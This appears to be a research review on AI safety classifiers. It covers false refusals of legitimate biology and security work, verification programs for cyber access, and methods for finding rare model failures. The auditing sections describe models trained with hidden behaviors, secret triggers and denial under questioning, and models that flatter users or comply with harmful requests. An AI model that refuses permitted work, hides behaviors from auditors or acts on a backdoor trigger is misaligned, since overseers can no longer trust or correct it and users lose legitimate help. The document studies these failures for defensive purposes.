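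This comes closest to testing the thin-coverage explanation on a current system, and it offers some support. A classifier with more detailed examples of harmless biology blocked far less of it. But Anthropic changed the rules and the examples together, and the original classifier was broad by design, so we can't tell from the 85% figure how many of the earlier blocks came from a lack of examples. Anthropic says it checked that the new version still generally catches harmful and dual-use research requests, but it hasn't published how many it misses.

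Security work has improved less. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* tells Fable 5 users to expect high fallback rates for cybersecurity, and says that as of September 2026 the classifiers' false-positive rates were lowest in biology, distillation and AI development. They also check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so small error rates add up for an agent that reads a lot. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1 harmless file in 1,000, and its errors were independent, an agent reading 100 files would have about a 10% chance of at least one false block.

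*Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that cybersecurity fallbacks are less frequent on Opus 5 than on Fable 5. On Opus 5, a small detector monitors the model's internal activity on every request and sends anything it flags to a second model, which evaluates the input and output more carefully.

### The case for blocking

Anthropic mainly argues that nobody can reliably infer intent from text. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developing the blood-pressure drug captopril isolated toxic components of snake venom. Someone planning a biological weapon can describe the work as research of this kind, and sophisticated attackers know to do so. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons development.

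The argument also depends on costs. Let *q* be the chance that a request comes from someone who would use the answer to do harm, *M* the cost of answering that person, and *F* the cost of refusing someone legitimate. Blocking the request is worthwhile if

*q* × *M* > (1 − *q*) × *F*.

When *q* is small, this means roughly that *q* must exceed *F*/*M*. If helping one attacker does a million times as much harm as one false refusal, a company should block any request with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being malicious. Nearly everyone it blocked would be innocent, as tends to happen with any rare harm, but the policy could still be right. Passing blocked requests to a weaker model strengthens the case for blocking, because a user who gets a decent answer from Opus loses less than one who gets nothing.

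The strength of this argument depends on *M*, which should include only the harm that a refusal would prevent. Campbell and colleagues object that attackers can use models without safeguards, while defenders in ordinary organizations have to use the cautious ones. If an attacker had a 90% chance of getting equally good help elsewhere, *M* would shrink by 90%. Anthropic answers that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities available nowhere else. That is a serious reason to restrict virus design on a leading model, but a poor reason to refuse to summarize a public court judgment. *F* can also be large, because a hospital's security team that gets a refusal during an attack may lose much more than a few minutes.

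### Verifying who is asking

If a company can't judge intent from the text of a request, it can look for other information. Suppose 1 in 10,000 people who ask for help testing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) is an attacker, but only 1 in 10 million is an attacker among those whose identity and employer the company has checked. Under the one-in-a-million threshold above, the company should refuse people it hasn't checked and answer those it has, even though both send the same words. Typing "I am authorized" can't replace the check, because an attacker can easily type it too.

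Anthropic announced such a scheme alongside Opus 4.7. Since October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorized attacks on systems to find their weaknesses, writing exploits | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
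| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

An individual applying for Defense Access must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Red Team Access requires evidence of professional work. A small testing firm without a recognized accreditation, for instance, needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certifications, and a recent report, contract or client reference. Organizations must also confirm that they protect their accounts, since an attacker who stole one would get its owner's access. Every tier still prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data, among other things.

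OpenAI's equivalent is Trusted Access for Cyber, which it describes as a framework based on identity and trust. When OpenAI extended the program to GPT-5.5, The Decoder reported three levels of access: the public model with standard restrictions, the same model with looser filters for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, with the fewest restrictions, for authorized attacks on an organization's own defenses. GPT-5.5-Cyber is trained to refuse less, so the program changes the model's behavior as well as the classifiers around it. Individual users of the most permissive models must turn on stronger account security, according to IT Brief New Zealand.

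In August 2026 OpenAI added Blue and Red tiers and a new model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to Daybreak, its program for security partners, as TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports. Its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, came out on November 5. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that only a small number of approved customers could use it at first. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the company trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set.

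Both companies have similar programs for biology. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals more permissive safeguards. OpenAI offers a less restricted service to selected institutions and acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers.

These programs weaken the case for refusing everyone. Malware analysis and incident response, which the 2024 models often refused to help with at the student competition, now fall under Anthropic's lowest tier, with a target of two days for approval. But Anthropic warns that approved users may still run into refusals and blocks on permitted work. Some of the complaints about Opus 4.7 came from users whose exemptions didn't take effect when they used the model through its programming interface.

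Verification can also approve the wrong people. The five biology cases involved scientists, whom a credential check might well have approved. Verification will also exclude some honest applicants. The reasons for rejection in an earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* include an organization's legal environment and a customer base made up mainly of military, intelligence or police agencies. Students on Claude's free plan can't apply. A lawyer who runs a small model on a private computer has no company to verify them, so the model can judge the request only by its text.

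## How are weak regions found?

Users complain about false refusals, so companies hear about at least some of them. Many other failures on rare inputs go unnoticed until somebody searches for them. Some occur in groups that nobody has labeled, such as the patients without chest drains in the pneumothorax data.

### Slices and coherence

Researchers call the search for such groups slice discovery, where a slice is a coherent subgroup of the data. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, start from a trained model and a set of labeled examples. The aim is to find a subset *S* for which

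average loss in *S* > average loss over all the data + ε,

where ε is a margin set in advance. *S* should also be as coherent as possible, meaning that its members share something a person can recognize. The examples must be ones the model did not train on, because large networks fit their training examples so well that the remaining errors there reveal little.

Finding a weak region would be trivial if the region did not have to be coherent. A developer could sort the examples by loss and take the worst ones. That set would satisfy the inequality, but it would mix unrelated mistakes with mislabeled examples. It would also give little help in predicting new failures. If a model fails at random on 5% of photographs, a developer can always collect 50 failures, but the model will still be right on 95% of new photographs.

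Developers can act on a coherent slice. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera et al., 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that misses stop signs in snow. Once its developers can describe the problem in words, they can collect more images from snowy regions or delay the car's release there.

### Domino, step by step

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, developed a widely used method with three steps:

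1. **Embed.** A separate model, such as CLIP, turns each image into an embedding. CLIP learned from images paired with text, so it places a picture of a snowy road near the words "snowy road".
2. **Cluster.** An algorithm groups the examples by content and by type of error at the same time.
3. **Describe.** Domino averages the embeddings in a cluster, subtracts the average for the cluster's most common class, and searches a list of phrases for the one closest to what remains.

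The second step assumes that each example belongs to one of several hidden slices. The probability of an example in slice *j* is proportional to

P(*j*) × P(embedding | *j*) × P(true label | *j*)^γ × P(model's prediction | *j*)^γ.

The algorithm adjusts the slices until the observed data are as probable as possible. With γ = 0, it groups images by appearance alone. A larger γ favors slices in which the model makes the same kind of mistake, such as labeling photographs of empty sky as birds. If γ is too large, the slices group misclassified images that have little else in common.

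Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases where they knew the weak slice in advance, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino identified the slice in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For rare slices in photographs, its top-ranked description was the slice's name or a synonym 34.7% of the time, and the name was among its top ten descriptions 57.4% of the time.

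On photographs, using the tested classifier's own internal activity instead of CLIP's embeddings lowered the share of correct examples among the top ten in a slice by nearly 15 percentage points. This is probably because a model that never learned to distinguish a rare group doesn't separate it internally either. The drop was much smaller when the model's errors came from relying on a shortcut, because a model that uses chest drains to diagnose patients has to represent chest drains internally.

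### What newer methods change

Domino reaches coherence indirectly, through clustering. Yu and colleagues instead measure it and optimize it. They link each example to its nearest neighbors in the embedding space and define a slice's "manifold compactness" as

number of links inside the slice / number of examples in the slice.

A slice of similar images has many internal links, and a random collection has few. Their algorithm gives each example *i* a weight *w*ᵢ between 0 and 1 and chooses the weights that maximize

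Σ *w*ᵢℓᵢ + λ Σ *w*ᵢ*w*ⱼ*q*ᵢⱼ,

where ℓᵢ is the model's loss on example *i*, *q*ᵢⱼ is 1 if *j* is one of *i*'s nearest neighbors and 0 otherwise, and λ sets how much coherence counts. A cap on the total weight limits the size of the slice.

In 886 test cases, the new method also scored higher than Domino on compactness, but this is weak evidence because the method optimizes compactness. Recovering slices that the researchers already knew about is a better test. For rare slices, 61.1% of the new method's top ten examples belonged to the right slice, compared with 52.5% for Domino and 28.7% and 18.1% for two other methods.

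Yu and colleagues also tried the method on data where they had not planted a weakness. A model that recognized 76.4% of people with blond hair was right on only 33.8% of the slice the method found, and a random sample from this slice showed only men. Domino found a slice where the model did almost as badly, at 34.6%, but that slice mixed men and women, so the cause of the errors was harder to see. Because the new method needs only a loss for each example, it also works for tasks other than classification. In driving images, it found that pedestrians at night were a weak slice for an object detector.

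*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) compared the usual practice of splitting patients by recorded information, such as age and sex, with a version of Domino that doesn't need the true labels to form its groups. On chest X-rays, this version of Domino consistently found groups in which the model's accuracy was below 60%, compared with around 90% for most groups. Splitting patients by 20 recorded attributes did not reveal any group that weak.

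Bissoto and colleagues found a group of 721 benign and 17 malignant skin lesions on which the model was only 5% accurate, so it must have called at least 680 of the benign lesions malignant. The low accuracy may be an artifact of the clustering, which was based partly on the model's predictions and so may have grouped together mostly lesions that the model called malignant. When cancer is rare, most of those will be false positives. The discovered groups did tend to share visible features such as color, so there may also be a real weakness, but a doctor would have to look at the images to find out.

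### Are people's conclusions correct?

Most evaluations of slice discovery check whether an algorithm recovers a known slice or whether its output looks coherent. Johnson and colleagues tested whether the slices lead people to correct beliefs about a model. They showed 15 computer science students slices from two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, and from a baseline that picked misclassified images at random. Participants saw 20 images for each slice and wrote a hypothesis about where the model fails, such as "broccoli on pizza".

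The researchers then looked for up to 40 images that matched each description, whether or not the model had failed on them. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points lower than its accuracy on that type of object overall. Of the 180 hypotheses, 136 had enough matching images to test.

| Source of the images | Correct hypotheses |
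|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Even with Domino, more than a quarter of the hypotheses were wrong.

Coherence did not help people tell correct hypotheses from wrong ones. When a description fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, it was correct 60% of the time, almost the same as the 61% for all hypotheses based on the two algorithms. The three participants who saw each slice also often disagreed, giving equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the algorithms' slices.

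Johnson and colleagues suggest that the algorithms cause this problem because they are designed to look for examples the model gets wrong. Suppose a model detects 90% of trains, whether or not they are in snow, and the data includes 1,000 photographs of trains in snow. The model misses about 100 of them. An algorithm that looks for similar errors might return 20 of these misses, and anyone who saw them would conclude that the model can't handle snow, even though it detects 90% of the trains in snow.

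*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) responds to this criticism with semantic slicing, which collects all the examples of a concept instead of only the failures. For example, if a classifier seems to mislabel harmless comments about Muslims as toxic, a user of the paper's tool, SemSlicer, can name the concept "Muslim". SemSlicer turns the concept into a yes-or-no question, and a language model answers it for every comment in the dataset. This finds comments that a keyword search would miss, such as one that mentions only Saudi Arabia. The user can then measure the classifier's error on the whole group.

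Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 groups with known members. The models did significantly worse than average on seven of them. SemSlicer identified all seven and wrongly flagged one other group. One of the seven made up about 0.5% of its dataset, or roughly 30 comments. SemSlicer's selection for that group overlapped only loosely with the human labels but still revealed the weakness.

Labeling 6,000 comments cost about $1.70 per concept, compared with an estimated $432 for human labelers. At that price, developers can test many hypotheses, but they still have to come up with them. Yang and colleagues therefore see slice discovery as a way to generate hypotheses and semantic slicing as a way to test them.

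### Model diff amplification

These methods work best with a large set of inputs and a clear right answer for each. But chatbots produce long, open-ended responses, and a harmful response can be rare even when the prompt is common. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, published *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), which describes a way to make some of these harmful responses more common.

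The method compares a model before and after a round of training. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The researchers calculate

amplified logits = logits after + α × (logits after − logits before),

with α above zero, choose a token using the amplified logits, and repeat. In terms of probabilities,

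amplified probability ∝ probability after × (probability after / probability before)^α.

Suppose training raised a word's probability tenfold, from 0.01% to 0.1%. With α = 1, amplification raises it roughly tenfold again, to about 1%. A harmful response usually contains several such words, so its overall probability can rise much more.

Goodfire tried this in three cases:

| Case | Ordinary sampling | Amplified sampling |
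|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to a question about a husband, after fine-tuning on medical advice that was 5% bad | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| Compliance with a request to "say something harmful", after 5% of a reinforcement-learning run | None in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| A phrase that a model learned to produce only after a secret trigger, tested without the trigger | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

The second case is useful as an early warning. By the end of the full training run, the model complied with that request about once in 100 samples without amplification. Developers could have learned about the change after a twentieth of the run. The stakes were low, since the harmful responses were mostly rude remarks about a birthday party.

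The first two cases used prompts the researchers had already chosen, and the question about the husband came from earlier work on the same kind of failure. In both cases, amplification made a rare output common but was not used to search for a rare input. The third case used random prompts from real conversations. This worked because the secret phrase leaked slightly into conversations without the trigger. Goodfire notes that a perfect version of such a model would never produce the phrase without the trigger.

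Amplification also brings out only behavior that training changed, so it can miss the many failures in thinly covered regions that training left in place. For example, if a model complied with harmful requests in Khmer before safety training and still does, there is little difference to amplify.

Goodfire warns that the method detects behaviors but greatly overstates how common they are. Pernice and Aranguri (2026) and *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) have since combined two models in similar ways to estimate failure rates, which is a separate problem from finding the failures.

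If α is too large, the amplified model's text stops making sense. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by not generating text. It runs both versions of a model on ordinary documents and lists the tokens whose logits rose most often. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking, for instance, may give a higher logit to "cake" even in unrelated text. In models with implanted biases, the list pointed to about a third of the biases without any targeted questions. The choice of documents mattered, since a multilingual collection revealed some behaviors that depended on the language of the request and that the usual web text did not reveal.

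### Searching the training data

Developers can also look for the cause of a strange behavior before they see the behavior. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) studied OLMo 2 7B before and after preference training. The later version complied with some harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, such as "no more than 50 words". Both versions refused without that instruction, so a test using only plain harmful requests would not have revealed the change.

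Goodfire looked for such changes, without knowing them in advance, by comparing two differences in the model's internal activity. The first is between the old and new versions' responses to a test prompt, and the second is between the preferred and rejected responses in a training example. When the two differences point in a similar direction, the training example may have caused the change. Grouping prompts and examples this way produced clusters for longer greetings, new formatting and compliance with harmful requests. The harmful-request cluster mixed plain requests with ones that included a format instruction, and Goodfire doesn't claim that the clusters alone would have revealed the format pattern.

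Ai2 (2026), which makes Olmo, reports that Goodfire used Olmo 3's preference data to predict which behaviors training would strengthen. The results included a greater willingness to write fan fiction about characters who pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, a behavior that probably nobody would have written a test for. The method requires access to the preference data.

### Automated auditors

Another approach is to have one language model investigate another. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for this purpose, training each to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to admit to the behavior when asked. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. A run succeeded if any guess was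 right.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. The tool used another language model to write many varied text openings, had the target model continue them, and gave the investigator all the results. The investigator's success rate did not improve when it had to write such openings itself, which suggests that the tool helped because its openings were varied.

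The investigator did slightly worse, at 30.9%, when it also had transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor that turns short descriptions of scenarios into long conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues used Petri's 106 default scenarios, many of which give the model a chance to commit high-stakes sabotage. The transcripts helped the investigator identify deference to users even when they are wrong, a behavior that tends to appear over several turns. It identified this behavior in 41 of 64 runs with Petri and 17 without. But it identified a behavior related to animal welfare in only 37 runs with Petri, compared with 60 without.

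These success rates probably overstate how often an auditor would find a rare failure. Some behaviors, including flattery, appeared in ordinary conversation, and those were the ones the investigator reliably found by chatting. The best tool also helped most with models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it. It helped only modestly with models that had learned from examples of the behavior, which is closer to how a chatbot would normally learn an unwanted behavior.

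### Examples or a correct guess

All these searches need either some examples from the weak region or a correct guess about where to generate them. The rare slices in Domino's tests made up 1–10% of their class. A region that receives 1 in 10,000 inputs would contribute about two of the 22,263 chest X-rays that Bissoto and colleagues used to form their groups, too few to make a cluster. Developers would need about 200,000 labeled images to expect 20 examples from such a region, the number that Johnson and colleagues showed for each slice.

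A search for errors can also miss a weak group despite having examples from it, if those examples don't trigger the weakness. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (Mansouri, 2026) studied a classifier that was 92% accurate on photographs of waterbirds in front of water. Moving the same birds onto other water backgrounds made little difference, but moving them onto land cut accuracy to 40.6%. Searching only the original photographs for errors would have missed this group.

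Language models can easily write new inputs, so developers don't need to wait for examples. But a person or model still has to think of the right kind of input. An auditor that never writes in Khmer won't find a failure that occurs only in Khmer. Pathmanathan and Huang's reward-guided search for bad responses had a similar limitation, because it began with prompts already in the training data. Real users send kinds of requests that no tester would think of, which is one reason to test a new model by replaying past conversations.

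A failure that leaves traces elsewhere is a partial exception. Amplification exposed the secret phrase without the trigger, and *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that a little additional training can also reveal hidden behaviors when the trigger is unknown. The result is from controlled settings, and the paper leaves a comparison with other auditing methods to future work. An ordinary gap in coverage may not leave such traces.

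Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like Domino can give developers a false sense of security when a model fails on slices the tool did not find. They recommend that developers also continue to test models on accurately labeled, representative data.

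## How can a failure rate be estimated when tests show no failures?

Finding a failure doesn't reveal how often it happens, and many tests find no failures at all. A clean test still provides some information, because a high failure rate would probably have produced at least one failure. Suppose a model fails each test independently with probability *p*. The chance that it passes all *n* tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives

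*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

If *n* tests show no failures, the rule of three gives 3/*n* as a 95% upper bound on the true failure rate. If the rate were higher than that, there would have been less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures.

The bound is 0.3% after 1,000 clean tests and 3 in a million after 1,000,000. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 traffic of 2.5 billion messages a day, the first bound allows up to 7.5 million failures a day and the second up to 7,500. A developer would need 7.5 billion clean tests to bring the bound down to one failure a day. The true rate might be far below the bound, or even zero, but the tests can't show that.

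The bound also assumes that the tests are independent, that they come from the same distribution as real use, and that the grader catches every failure. If the grader catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. A developer might run 1,000 tests by collecting 100 responses to each of 10 queries, but these tests cover only 10 independent inputs. Even if all 1,000 responses are fine, the model could always fail on up to 26% of queries.

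Ordinary sampling is inefficient even when it finds failures. The typical relative error of the estimated rate is about 1/√(*np*), where *np* is the expected number of failures. With 10 expected failures, the typical error is 32%. For a failure rate of one in a million, reaching that precision takes 10 million tests.

### Importance sampling

Testers can do much better if they know roughly where the failures are. Importance sampling draws more tests from the places where failures are common, then corrects for having done so. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of input *x* in real use, and let *f*(*x*) be 1 if the model fails on *x* and 0 if it doesn't. The failure rate is

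*P* = Σ *p*(*x*) *f*(*x*).

Now choose another distribution, *q*(*x*), to draw the tests from. Multiplying and dividing by *q*(*x*) changes nothing:

*P* = Σ *q*(*x*) × [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] × *f*(*x*).

The right-hand side is an average over inputs drawn from *q*. A tester can therefore draw *n* inputs from *q* and estimate the failure rate as

(1/*n*) × the sum of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over the inputs where the model failed.

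The ratio *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) is the input's weight. If the tester draws an input 1,000 times as often as users send it, each failure on it counts as one thousandth of a failure.

For example, suppose 1 in 10,000 queries to a chatbot is in Khmer, and the chatbot fails on half of those and on nothing else. Its true failure rate is 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000. An ordinary test of 1,000 queries has a 95% chance of finding no failures. If the tester instead draws half of the 1,000 queries from Khmer, each Khmer query has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The test should find about 250 failures, which gives an estimate of 250 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.00005, the true failure rate.

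The typical error of this estimate is about 5%. Ordinary sampling would need almost 7 million queries to be that precise. But the tester has to know how common Khmer queries are in real use. If their true share is twice what the tester thinks, the estimate will be half what it should be, however many queries the test includes.

### When the sampling distribution is wrong

The ideal sampling distribution would draw only inputs on which the model fails, in proportion to how often users send them. Every test would then have the same weight, *P*, and a single test would give the exact failure rate. But a tester would need to know *P* already to calculate that weight, so practical methods can only approximate this distribution.

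A poor approximation can produce a very misleading estimate. Suppose the chatbot also fails on half of all Sinhala queries, which are as common as Khmer ones, and the tester doesn't know this. The true failure rate is then 0.0001. The tester still draws half the queries from Khmer and the other half from ordinary traffic, so a test of 1,000 queries will probably include no Sinhala. In about 97.5% of tests, the estimate will be around 0.00005, half the true rate. In the other 2.5%, the test includes a Sinhala failure with a weight of about 2, and the estimate rises to around 0.002, 20 times the true rate.

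The method is unbiased, meaning that its estimates average out to the right answer over many tests, but the estimate from a single test can still be far off. The Khmer results would also agree closely with each other, so the error calculated from the sample in the usual way would be small, and the estimate would look precise. If the tester had drawn only Khmer queries, even the average over many tests would be wrong, because *q* must give some probability to every input on which the model can fail.

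The same mathematics applies to a model's possible responses to one query. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) give a real example in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, using a small story-writing model and a classifier that scores how toxic each story is. They set up two existing methods to sample stories that scored at least 5. Both methods estimated the rate of such stories to within 8% of a reference based on about a million ordinary samples. They then lowered the threshold to 3 and reused the same stories. The reference rate was 2.9 in 10,000, but the two methods gave only 1.1 and 1.2 in 10,000 because they had concentrated on very toxic stories and drawn too few moderately toxic ones.

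A tester could avoid this by sampling again for the new threshold. But definitions of harm often change after a test, and a developer may not realize that the old samples no longer cover the new definition.

### Rare inputs in small transformers

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared several ways to estimate such probabilities in language models. They credit Webb and colleagues (2019) with earlier work on image models. Their task is deliberately simple. A small language model reads a random string of tokens and chooses the single most likely next token. How often will it choose a particular one? In symbols, the aim is to estimate

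P(*M*(*x*) = *t*),

where *x* is a random input, *M*(*x*) is the model's choice and *t* is the target token. The choice involves no randomness, so the same input always gives the same result. Despite the "rare outputs" in the title, a rare result here comes from a rare input.

The models had one, two or four layers. The inputs came from eight distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters, in which each token is drawn independently. Wu and Hilton could therefore calculate the exact probability of any input, which importance sampling requires. The target tokens had probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution.

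They tested two families of methods. The first is importance sampling with an automated search for inputs that produce the target token. One version uses gradients to find which tokens at each position would make the target more likely, then draws those tokens more often. Another starts with a random input and repeatedly makes small changes to it, favoring those that raise the target's score. Both then weight the results as described above.

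The second family, activation extrapolation, can estimate how often a model produces the target without finding any input that triggers it. It records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to it, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the target. In the simplest version, researchers measure the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit on each input, and fit a bell curve to these gaps. Suppose the target's logit is on average 10 below the highest, with a standard deviation of 2. The gap would have to shrink by 5 standard deviations to close, which would happen about 3 times in 10 million if the bell curve is accurate that far from the average.

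A more elaborate version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits each record of internal activity into two parts, one of which points in the direction that favors the target. It then pairs every first part with every second part. A thousand records yield a million combinations, and some may produce the target even if none of the original records did. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently, which they may not.

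Importance sampling gave better estimates than activation extrapolation in Wu and Hilton's comparison, and both did better than ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton argue that activation extrapolation is still worth developing because of how developers might use the estimates.

### Training a model to lower the estimate

A developer who can estimate how often a model misbehaves can also train the model to lower that estimate. With importance sampling, the estimate is above zero only if the search has found inputs that cause misbehavior, and training lowers it by changing what the model does on those inputs. This is essentially adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a model fail and train the model to handle them. Wu and Hilton therefore describe minimizing an estimated probability as a generalization of adversarial training. Any method of searching for bad inputs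 can also become an importance-sampling method, as long as the tester can calculate the weights.

Activation extrapolation could estimate the probability of failures that no search will find. For example, a model might misbehave only when its input contains the prime factors of a certain enormous number. Importance sampling would never find such an input, so it would give an estimate of zero, and adversarial training would have no failures to train on. The model's internal activity might still show that it checks for the factors and what it would do if it found them. If a method could estimate the probability of misbehavior from this activity, training could aim to reduce that estimate.

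The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* makes a similar case for estimates that don't rely on finding a bad input, and suggests they could reduce risks such as deceptive behavior by AI systems. That is still a hope for future methods. The methods Wu and Hilton tested fit fairly simple distributions to the activity of tiny models, and nobody has shown that they would detect a hidden trigger of this kind.

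### Which estimator is best depends on the scoring

In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu, in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, questioned how Wu and Hilton had scored the methods. If *P* is the true probability and *E* the estimate, the original score was

*P*/*E* − ln(*P*/*E*) − 1,

where lower is better. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 and one ten times too high scores 1.4, so the score punishes underestimates more. That makes sense for safety, but an estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty. Importance sampling often gives exactly zero for the rarest tokens, because the search finds no input that produces them.

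Wu and Hilton dealt with this by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula whose settings they chose using the true probabilities of other tokens. A developer who needed to estimate a rare failure rate in practice would not have true probabilities to use for this. Parulekar and Liu instead propose a penalty that stays finite:

penalty = ∫ |*t* − *P*| / (*t* + ε)^α d*t*, taken between *P* and *E*.

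The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when *E* is zero. The exponent α controls how heavily the score penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5, the score penalizes an estimate ten times too low about as much as one ten times too high, and above 1.5 it penalizes the low one more. With α = 2 and ε = 0, the formula gives the original score.

They also tested their own new estimator. Like activation extrapolation, it works with the model's internal activity instead of its inputs, but it approaches the rare event in stages. A one-in-a-million event can be broken into six events that each have a 1-in-10 chance once the previous one has happened. The method starts with about 1,000 samples of internal activity, keeps those that come closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. Multiplying the shares kept at each stage gives an estimate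 of the overall probability.

On Wu and Hilton's benchmark with α = 1.5, the new estimator had the lowest penalty for the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD for the two-layer model. With α = 2, QLD did better than the new estimator. QLD tends to overestimate, particularly for the rarest tokens, which helps it when the score penalizes underestimates heavily. The new estimator was less biased on average, but its errors varied more from token to token.

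Activation-based methods did better than importance sampling in this comparison, whereas Wu and Hilton had found the opposite. The main reason is probably that the zeros now counted against importance sampling without any adjustment. A method that overestimates may be the safer choice for someone deciding whether to release a model that could cause a catastrophe, but it would be a poor choice for a team with hundreds of possible failures to investigate and time for only a few.

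Parulekar and Liu tested the same tiny models as Wu and Hilton, and they don't know whether their results would hold for larger models. The "true" probabilities are also uncertain for the rarest tokens. A one-in-a-billion token should turn up only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so its measured frequency has a typical error of 48%.

### Rare inputs in commercial models

Breaking a rare event into stages also works for models whose internal activity outsiders can't see. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used it to estimate how often random prompts cause extremely long responses, which are expensive to produce. They generated random prompts of 40 tokens from the vocabulary of a small open model, then proceeded as follows:

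1. Send 1,000 random prompts to the model being tested and keep the 100 with the longest responses.
2. Make small random changes to those prompts, keeping a changed prompt only if its response is at least as long as the current cutoff.
3. Use the new set of 1,000 to raise the cutoff, again keeping the top tenth, and repeat until the cutoff reaches the target length.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the cutoffs rose from 878 tokens to 1,719, then 8,118, then the target of 20,000. In the last set, 33.5% of the prompts led to responses that long, so the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. This took 3,700 queries, which would have produced only one such response on average with ordinary sampling. For GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning effort, the estimate was 1.3%.

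These figures are poor evidence of how often real users get such responses, because real users don't type random tokens. A safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts sent to Claude. When the researchers generated prompts from a different model's vocabulary, some estimates changed by a factor of up to 100. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their results as a way to compare models on the same prompts, not as estimates of how common the behavior is in use. On one set of prompts, the estimates for ten open models ranged from 0.13% to 100%.

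They checked their method against ordinary sampling in four cases, and the average estimates agreed. They make no claims about its accuracy for much rarer events. They made the open models' responses deterministic, so those estimates concern only rare inputs. The commercial models' responses were partly random, so the estimates for those models mix rare inputs with rare outputs.

### Rare outputs for a fixed query

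For a fixed query, we only need to estimate its elicitation probability, the chance that a single sampled response shows the behavior. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how often a small test misses such responses. The researchers sent 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

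Collecting 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so they turned to importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to create a version that is more likely to give harmful answers, sampled answers from this version, and weighted them to find out how often the original would give them. The weight of an answer is

probability under the original model / probability under the altered model.

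The probability of an answer under either model is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small differences compound quickly. If the altered model makes each of 100 tokens 10% more likely, the answer's weight is 1/1.1^100, or about 0.00007. The more the altered model differs from the original, the more the weights vary, and a few answers can determine the whole estimate. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the altered model with the original and can switch back to the original partway through an answer. They use a tenth of the requests to choose the settings that should give the most reliable estimates.

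The method's estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, it could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. It also worked for estimating rates of flattery and made-up facts in response to harmless but leading questions, and it helped most when the behavior was rarest.

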